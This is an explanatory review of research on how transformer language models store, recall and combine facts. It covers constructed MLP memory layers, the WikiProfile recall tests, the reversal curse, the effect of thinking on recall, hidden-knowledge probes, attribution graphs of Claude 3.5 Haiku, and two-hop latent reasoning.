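If the theory is right, we should be able to write down the weights of a fact-storing layer without training it. A team at Stanford has done this in two ways. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each key into a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The decoder, a single matrix, expands the code into a vector that matches the right value better than any other value. This works because random projections can map many vectors into few dimensions and keep them distinguishable. The layer needs 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one Nichani and colleagues construct.

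The number of weights needed also depends on how easily the model can tell the values apart. Suppose one value is the vector e, of length 1, and another is 2e. An output of e scores 1 for the first value and 2 for the second, so the model picks the second even when the first is correct. The best output for the first value is −e, which scores −1 for the first and −2 for the second. Dugan and colleagues call their measure of this difficulty decodability. In their tests, it explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the size of layer needed, for both trained and constructed layers.

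Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, present a simpler layer, which follows directly from the sum of outer products. Two random matrices, A and G, each multiply the input, and the layer multiplies the two results entry by entry:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

The last matrix, B, is again a sum of outer products, B = Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ. The output is therefore

B φ(x) = Σ_i v_i (φ(k_i) · φ(x)) ≈ Σ_i v_i (k_i · x)²

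which is the formula of Nichani and colleagues with q = 2. For random, evenly spread keys and values, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts and C a constant. A variant that adapts to the data needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues, or 15 to 63 times fewer inside a transformer.

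The margin matters because attention never delivers a perfectly clean key. When Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing layers into a small transformer, a layer that gave the correct output for every clean key still failed if its margin was close to zero. Dugan and colleagues had already found that spacing out the values let a layer hold more facts but made its output more sensitive to small changes in the input, which made the layer harder to use within a transformer.

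Both teams then tested whether replacing a transformer's MLP layer changes the facts the transformer recalls. Dugan and colleagues took a one-layer transformer and replaced its MLP with one that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3 per cent. When they changed 10 per cent of the facts, this method scored twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and a newer editing method. Garcia and colleagues report a nearly perfect score in their version of the test, where earlier methods scored as low as about 30 per cent.

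This is the clearest case so far of facts stored in a known place, but the researchers had to arrange it. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that they removed the residual connections so that no information could bypass the MLP, and fixed parts of the attention layer so that it could not store facts itself. The layers they swapped in this test were also trained rather than constructed. The comparison with ROME is a little unfair too, because building a replacement layer requires a complete list of the facts that should stay the same. Nobody has such a list for Llama, and Llama's facts are not confined to one layer.

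A constructed layer proves that a given number of weights is enough to store a given set of facts, but not that training finds the same arrangement. The number of facts a trained layer can store grows similarly with size, but the encoder-decoder and the sum of outer products both have this growth despite working differently, so we can't use it to determine which of them a trained layer resembles. Trained layers also still hold more facts per weight than the ones Garcia and colleagues constructed. The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a theorem that any MLP can be rewritten as a sum of outer products, given enough varied inputs. This algebraic identity holds even for an untrained MLP with random weights.

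Constructed layers are still useful as stand-ins for studying the rest of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) froze a hand-built MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained its attention to infer a relation from examples, such as "Albert Einstein, Germany", and apply it to Marie Curie. The attention pattern was similar when they used a pretrained MLP instead. For simplicity, they used perpendicular vectors, which are very wasteful. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 possible answers, their layer would need 3 million neurons.

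### Facts in the embeddings instead

All of these constructions take the vectors for subjects as given and put the facts in the layer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the facts in the subject vectors. Each subject's initial vector contains all its attributes, with one block of entries for each relation. The MLP only keeps the block for the relation in the question and sets the others to zero. The length of the vectors grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects, and the MLP can be small.

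This does not reduce the total storage needed, because the facts now take up room in the table of initial vectors. In their experiments, one-layer transformers learned up to 16 random relations for 4,096 subjects perfectly with vectors of 128 entries, or eight table entries per fact. When the researchers froze the table at random values, so that the facts had to be stored in the other weights, the model needed vectors of at least 512 entries for 16 relations.

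To find out what the MLP had learned, they froze the trained model and made up a new set of facts. They calculated subject vectors that encoded these facts in the same format and put the vectors into the table. The frozen MLP often gave the new answers without further training, so it had learned to select an attribute rather than to store particular ones. This is the opposite of the swap test, in which the facts moved with the MLP.

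The two kinds of storage also produce different errors. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short for the 16 relations, between 78 and 84 per cent of the wrong answers were another attribute of the same subject, as if the model had named a person's employer when asked for their university. Such errors were much less common in models with a frozen table and similar accuracy (39 per cent against 84 in one comparison).

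In five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, Ravfogel and colleagues found only indirect evidence for this account. They trained probes to predict an attribute's output vector from the vector at the last token of a name. On an established set of Wikipedia facts that three of the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best at about three-quarters of the models' depth, well above the initial vectors. This fits entity enrichment, but it doesn't show that the models use the information as the small transformers do. The layers also still have to store much of the information themselves. The embedding table has no single row for "Michael Jordan", so whatever the layers add about basketball must come from their own weights.

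## Facts that are stored but not recalled: the WikiProfile tests

When a model fails to name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compare missing facts to empty shelves and inaccessible ones to lost keys. More training data or a larger model may supply a missing fact, but neither is an obvious remedy for one that is stored but not recalled.

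### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to separate the two kinds of failure. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Wikipedia names Love and Money before it names Paterson. The direct question follows this order, giving the band and asking for the bassist, while the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with the three others.

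Two of the ten questions test storage. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and must continue it. In the other, it reads the passage without its last, unfinished sentence and then answers the direct question. Four questions test recall by asking the direct and the reverse question without the passage, each in a formal and a casual wording. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of those recall questions.

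The model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. If c answers are right and i are wrong, the grade for question q is g(q) = c / (c + i), which leaves out answers too vague to mark. The two definitions are:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage questions

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions

The researchers test recall both with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. They test storage only without thinking, because a model could otherwise work out a fact that it hasn't stored.

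Each fact then has one of five profiles for a given model. Direct recall means the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking. Recall with thinking means it has encoded the fact but knows it only when it thinks first. Recall failure means it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it even after thinking. Encoding failure means it hasn't encoded the fact and doesn't know it. Occasionally a model fails both storage questions but knows the fact with thinking, which the researchers call inference without encoding. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the 13 models tested.

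| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
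| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, that share fell to 11 to 12 per cent. Most of their remaining errors were therefore recall failures.

The Gemma 3 models come from one family and differ mainly in size. From 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Recall failures rose because the larger models had encoded many more facts, and a model can have a recall failure only for a fact it has encoded. The smallest model had encoded just 14 per cent of the facts and directly recalled 6 per cent of those, whereas the largest directly recalled 47 per cent of the facts it had encoded. These figures suggest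 that recall improves with size, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The definitions create some of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would then encode 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, of the facts but know only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, even though the tests were equally hard.

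Real results aren't independent, since a model that can answer a question in one wording can usually answer it in another, so the effect must be smaller than this. Even on the two direct questions alone, which ask for the same answer as the storage questions, GPT-5 failed at least one for 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. Storage and recall do still differ, but "a quarter to a third" includes facts for which the model missed only one question in four.

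The storage questions may also give the model too much help. Some of the passages, which average 116 words, may contain enough clues to guess the answer. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, for example by ruling out "South Africa" as the answer after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma was given the same passages and could supply only 14 per cent of the facts, which suggests that this mostly worked. But a larger model has stored more about the surrounding subject and can make better guesses. Testing without thinking doesn't rule out such guesses either, since a model can sometimes combine stored facts without writing anything down. A stricter check would use passages about events from after the model's training, because any right answer would then have to be a guess or an inference.

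The figure of 95 to 98 per cent also applies only to the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and many other websites repeat what it says. The same models may have stored far fewer facts from local newspapers or company reports, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other sources. Even for Wikipedia, a model with enough room doesn't necessarily store every fact. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion weights would be enough to store Wikipedia's facts, but Gemma 3, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23 per cent of those in WikiProfile.

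Finally, a badly written question can look like a recall failure. The researchers checked 237 facts on which four of the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors. Faulty questions probably explain a few of the recall failures, but they can't explain most of them.

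### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Researchers had noticed one kind of recall failure well before WikiProfile. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained versions of GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always before the description for some celebrities and always after it for others. They then asked the models new questions in both directions.

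| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. For the name-first facts, the researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the data and found no detectable difference. Smaller models did no better, and including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders didn't help.

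Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. When they asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 gave a correct name 79 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal details about private people. However, Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

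The models can infer that B is A if the prompt states that A is B, but they have trouble when they must recall the fact from their weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the vector for A, but not information about A to the vector for B. Chughtai and colleagues later proposed much the same cause for Pythia.

Changing how models are trained reduces the problem, as this explanation predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 per cent on one reversed task where Llama scored zero, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the word order within names and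 other chosen phrases. These models also did much better on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even trillions of tokens may contain them in only one order.

The effect is much milder in WikiProfile, perhaps because the training text contains many of its facts in both orders. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74.0 per cent. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

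The multiple-choice results show that the models have stored the fact and can use it when the answer is among the options. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one, but the results don't establish that. If Oasis is one of four options, a model can check whether each band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which requires only the association from band to club. It remains unclear whether the weights also contain the association from club to band, and the experiments with invented celebrities showed no sign of such a reverse association.

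### A biography the model can recite but not use

A fact may also be hard to recall because it appeared in too few wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2023 with an earlier set of biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained models on all the biographies and then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half, so the models could not have simply memorised the answers.

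In the basic version, each person had one biography, with its six sentences always in the same order. The models learned the biographies but could answer hardly any questions about the other half, regardless of model size or training length. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers gave each person several biographies with different wordings or shuffled the sentences.

To find out why, the researchers trained probes on the models' internal vectors. With varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the vectors at the name. With only one biography, the information was spread over the other words. If a person's birth date, birth city, university and major always come before their employer, the model can use all of them together to predict the employer. Training then does little to link the employer to the name alone, which is all that a question provides.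 Shuffling sometimes puts the employer right after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name.

Adding the questions earlier also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the models answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with a single biography per person. The models apparently learned from the questions to store facts so that they could retrieve them from a name alone. Including several varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Fine-tuning on questions after the biographies, when the models had already stored the facts in a less accessible form, had much less effect.

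On this account, rare facts should be especially hard to recall, since the training text probably contains them in few wordings. The WikiProfile results fit this prediction. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 per cent of those from the unpopular ones. Page visits are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training, so the true difference between common and rare facts may be larger.

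Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between their formal and casual questions. This need not conflict with the biography experiments, because Calderon's team varied the wording of the question, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the training text. A model that has learned a fact from many texts should be able to answer both versions of a question about it.

### Why thinking helps with simple questions

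Thinking helps models recall many of the facts they have encoded but can't recall directly. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of these facts by thinking, compared with less than 20 per cent of facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

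The Gemma models had not been trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This made the three larger ones more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently, as if they were only trying more answers. The models trained to think improved on both measures. But thinking takes time and computation, and to decide when a question needs it, a model must judge whether it can recall the answer without thinking.

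It isn't obvious why thinking should help, since there is nothing to work out about where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, in which thinking can be switched on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and took up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking raised the chance of at least one right answer for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Lucky guesses can inflate this measure when there are many attempts, but accuracy with a single answer rose too. They found no evidence that questions needing several steps benefited more than simple ones, though only about a tenth of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need several steps.

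Some of the benefit of thinking comes from its length, regardless of what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame with no thinking or a single "Let me think.", but the right year with the long filler.

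Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. Each extra token gives the model another position at which its layers can process the question, and the final position can draw on the results. Fixed filler only adds parallel computation and can't lengthen the sequence of layers that information passes through, although they describe it as a way around the network's limited depth. Real thinking can add depth because each token the model writes depends on its earlier computations and becomes input for the next ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

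With its own thinking, the model averaged 27.9 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions. Filler thus accounts for most of the gain when the model gives only one answer. On a measure that gives more weight to results with many attempts, no amount of filler matched real thinking, so the content of the thinking must also contribute.

The researchers call this contribution factual priming, meaning that related facts make the right one easier to recall. To test it, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked considerably better than adding meaningless text of similar length.

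In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to name the tenth king of Nepal but succeeded after listing the kings in order. It also succeeded without thinking when the researchers supplied the list with the answer removed. This may not be the best example of priming, since with a list of the first nine kings the model also doesn't have to count. Counting doesn't help with most of the simple questions, so it can't explain the benefit in general.

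The facts a model writes while thinking may be false, and false ones can harm its final answer. The researchers used another model with web search to check each fact separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4 per cent of cases when all the facts were correct and in 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact were still less likely to end in a right answer, though the difference was smaller. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error, because an attempt that starts badly may produce both. Whatever the cause, accuracy rose in a simulation that kept only attempts whose facts were all correct, from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent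 on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions.

### Right answers that never come up

A year earlier, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had looked for facts that a model holds but doesn't express. Instead of giving the model more context, they gave it possible answers and measured how well it could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Their score for a question is

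K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The researchers calculated K with rankings from several sources. Some used signals observable from outside the model, such as the probability that it would write an answer, or the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another came from a linear probe they trained on the model's internal vectors to recognise correct answers. If the probe produces a higher K than every outside measure, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

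For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Two of the candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

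The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best outside measure. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B, because Llama was better at judging answers when asked directly.

The researchers took 1,000 samples from the model for each question and added the correct answer to the candidates if it hadn't come up. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. One such answer was "Volvo Buses"; the model had produced "Volvo" but never the full name.

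Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge, but K measures only the order of the answers. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a 0.465 probability of being correct, slightly less than even odds. The comparison also favours the probe, because the researchers had trained it on correct and incorrect answers to about 2,000 other questions. And the probe is given the answer to score, as in a multiple-choice test. A high K therefore shows that the internal vectors contain information about which answer is right, but not that the model can reach that answer from the question.

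Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out facts that seem accessible only from inside a model. That would make hidden knowledge another form of recall failure and explain why choosing among many samples helps so little. The three models were right 21.2 per cent of the time when they always chose the most probable next token, and 23.7 per cent when the probe picked from 1,000 samples. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the samples.

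## Combining two stored facts: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Many ordinary questions need more than one fact. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, though Texas does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model that thinks before answering can write "Texas" first, but one that answers immediately must get to Texas and then to Austin in a single pass through its layers, unless it has learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

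### What an attribution graph is

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer.

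The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's MLP layers. They call the result a replacement model. Its outputs differ somewhat from Haiku's, so for each prompt they add a correction wherever the two disagree, and they copy the attention patterns from Haiku's own run. With these adjustments, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

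effect of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activity of feature s and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all such effects from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. According to *Circuit Tracing*, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. That can still leave hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand. For example, their Texas group includes a feature for the state's law and government. The published diagrams are therefore much simpler than the computation they describe.

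### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from the word "state". The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both groups then raise the score of "Austin", directly and through features that promote that word. This resembles how Pythia arrives at "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name and the word "sport", except that Haiku has to recall Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

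The graph also contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to those that promote "Austin". Many texts mention both cities, so Haiku could have learned this connection without using Texas.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the top answers became two other state capitals, Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent).

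*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports an experiment that replaced the Texas features with those of another state. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features became active. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The table gives this result and four similar ones from the paper. Strength is the activity of the inserted features as a multiple of their normal value.

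| Texas replaced by | City in the other prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku can look up a capital from a state it has worked out internally. A memorised link from Dallas can't explain "Sacramento", and the shortcut to Austin was too weak to prevent the change even though the Dallas features remained active. But the inserted features were two to eight times as active as usual, so the experiment doesn't measure how much Haiku relies on each route in a normal run. The researchers suggest that features for places other than US states had to be made more active because they fit less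 naturally into the computation for this prompt.

It is also unclear how typical the Dallas example is. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only cases from that quarter, including this one, and describe them as existence proofs.

Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to later tokens but not why the attention heads selected it. Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is also guaranteed, because the procedure holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers, such as the switch to Sacramento.

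### How often models take both steps

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the same two steps in three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. To answer one prompt, about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model must identify Stevie Wonder and then name his mother, Lula.

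To measure the step to Stevie Wonder, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of the song's title and recorded the log probability of the first token of his name. They then checked whether this score was higher for "Superstition" than for another singer's song, such as "Thriller". In a second test, they kept the song but changed the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of".

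For the step to his mother, they nudged the same vector in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder. If the model uses him to find the answer, its predictions should become more like those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

similarity = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the model's predictions for the two-hop and the direct prompt, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of predictions agree. The table shows how often each score moved in the expected direction at the best layer.

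| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the singer, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Identifying the singer, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Using the singer to find the answer | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information. This fits earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues, which found that larger models don't close the gap between knowing two facts and combining them.

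In the smallest model, both steps succeeded together in up to 46 per cent of cases when the song changed and 38 per cent when the relation changed, compared with 25 per cent by chance. These figures add little to the separate results, since we would expect about 45 per cent (0.71 × 0.64) in the song version if the two steps were statistically independent. The tests also count any movement in the right direction as a success, however small, and don't check whether the model gives the right answer.

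Results varied widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. According to the abstract, models used both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts for some types, but the threshold for the combined test was 0.8², or 64 per cent. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed this threshold when the named entity changed, compared with only 3 in the 13-billion-weight model. One type that passed in all three models asks for the national anthem of the country led by a named president.

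### When the first answer comes too late

A model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. To find out why, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any query that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". For each of six Llama and Pythia models, they then compared 172 to 656 queries that the model answered correctly with 202 to 595 that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

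The researchers read the internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a new prompt that lists names with short descriptions and lets the model continue. If the model writes "John Lennon", the vector must have contained enough information to identify him. They could read Lennon from the vector at "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly from early layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Lennon first became readable there at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly. Yoko Ono first became readable at the last token of the prompt, "is", at layer 13.5. Between these layers, attention heads passed information from "Imagine" to "is".

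Some queries may fail because the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that hold facts about his marriage, when it can no longer use them. In Llama 3 8B, Lennon appeared at layer 11.9 on average for the failed queries, three layers later than for the correct ones. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models he appeared slightly earlier for the failed queries, so timing probably doesn't explain all the failures.

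Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The earlier layers could then process information that had originally become available only after they had run. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failed queries, depending on the model and whether they patched at "Imagine" or at "is".

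These percentages count a query as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations (32 × 31 / 2) for each position, so some of the repairs may be luck, and a single combination chosen in advance would correct fewer queries. Back-patching also lets the model process the same information for longer, which could help even if no fact was out of reach. The result supports the idea that facts can arrive too late but doesn't prove that this caused each error. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, notes in its review of earlier work that higher layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

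### Why a model may need two copies of a fact

The layer that holds the second fact must come after the layer that supplies its key. Suppose that, when asked the question about "Imagine", the model identifies John Lennon at layer 12 but stores the name of his spouse only in layer 6. It can't answer, because information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one within a single pass. It can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because his name is in the prompt and reaches layer 6.

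No arrangement with one copy of each fact can satisfy this condition for every question. Suppose that Anna's best friend is Ben, Ben's is Carla, and Carla's is Anna, and that the model stores these facts in layers a, b and c. To name the best friend of each person's best friend, it needs

a < b, b < c and c < a

which is impossible. It must store at least one of the facts a second time in a later layer, or memorise the answer to one of the two-hop questions separately.

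*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this idea by measuring how much information models must store, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. The study finds that a model seems to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not when it writes out its reasoning. Storing two copies of each fact still takes much less storage than memorising every answer. With 1,000 people and 10 relations that each link a person to another, there are 10,000 facts, or 20,000 with two copies of each, compared with 100,000 two-hop questions. Very small models still sometimes got stuck memorising the two-hop answers, although combining the facts would have worked better.

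A model that writes down the intermediate answer doesn't need a second copy of the fact about the capital. Once it has written "Texas", the word passes through every layer, starting with the first, including any that store the capital. Thinking can therefore help with two-hop questions for a more specific reason than it helps with single facts.

Large models may already have some of the required copies of facts in later layers. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen end much later than the main ones. But those paths start from a name written in the prompt, so a vector for John Lennon that the model has computed at the word "Imagine" may not work as a key in the same layers.

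The steps also don't always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) argues that layer-by-layer recall can't explain when knowledge for later steps appears at the last token. It proposes that the accumulated context can also prompt this knowledge directly. Biran and colleagues' averages may show a trace of this. In three of their four Llama models, Yoko Ono appeared at the last token before John Lennon did, although Lennon had appeared even earlier at "Imagine". The averages cover different sets of queries, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct association, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, doesn't need the intermediate answer, so it isn't subject to the limit on layer order.

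*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) claims a broader division, with recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones. The evidence for this is weak. The study used 60 questions and one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and its list of layers that consistently specialise in reasoning contains only layers 1, 2 and 18. Many of the reasoning prompts also state the necessary facts, so they don't test whether the model can combine facts from its weights.

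Shortcuts and second copies both make facts harder to edit. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls the answer to a two-hop question instead of inferring it, changing the underlying facts won't change that answer. An edit that moved Dallas to California could leave the association between Dallas and Austin intact. If the model stores a fact in both an early and a late layer, an edit to the early copy may not affect questions that use the late one.

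### Facts learned separately

Dallas, Austin and Texas appear together in many texts, so it is hard to rule out that a model has seen the answer to the whole question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that combine them. The models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned separately.

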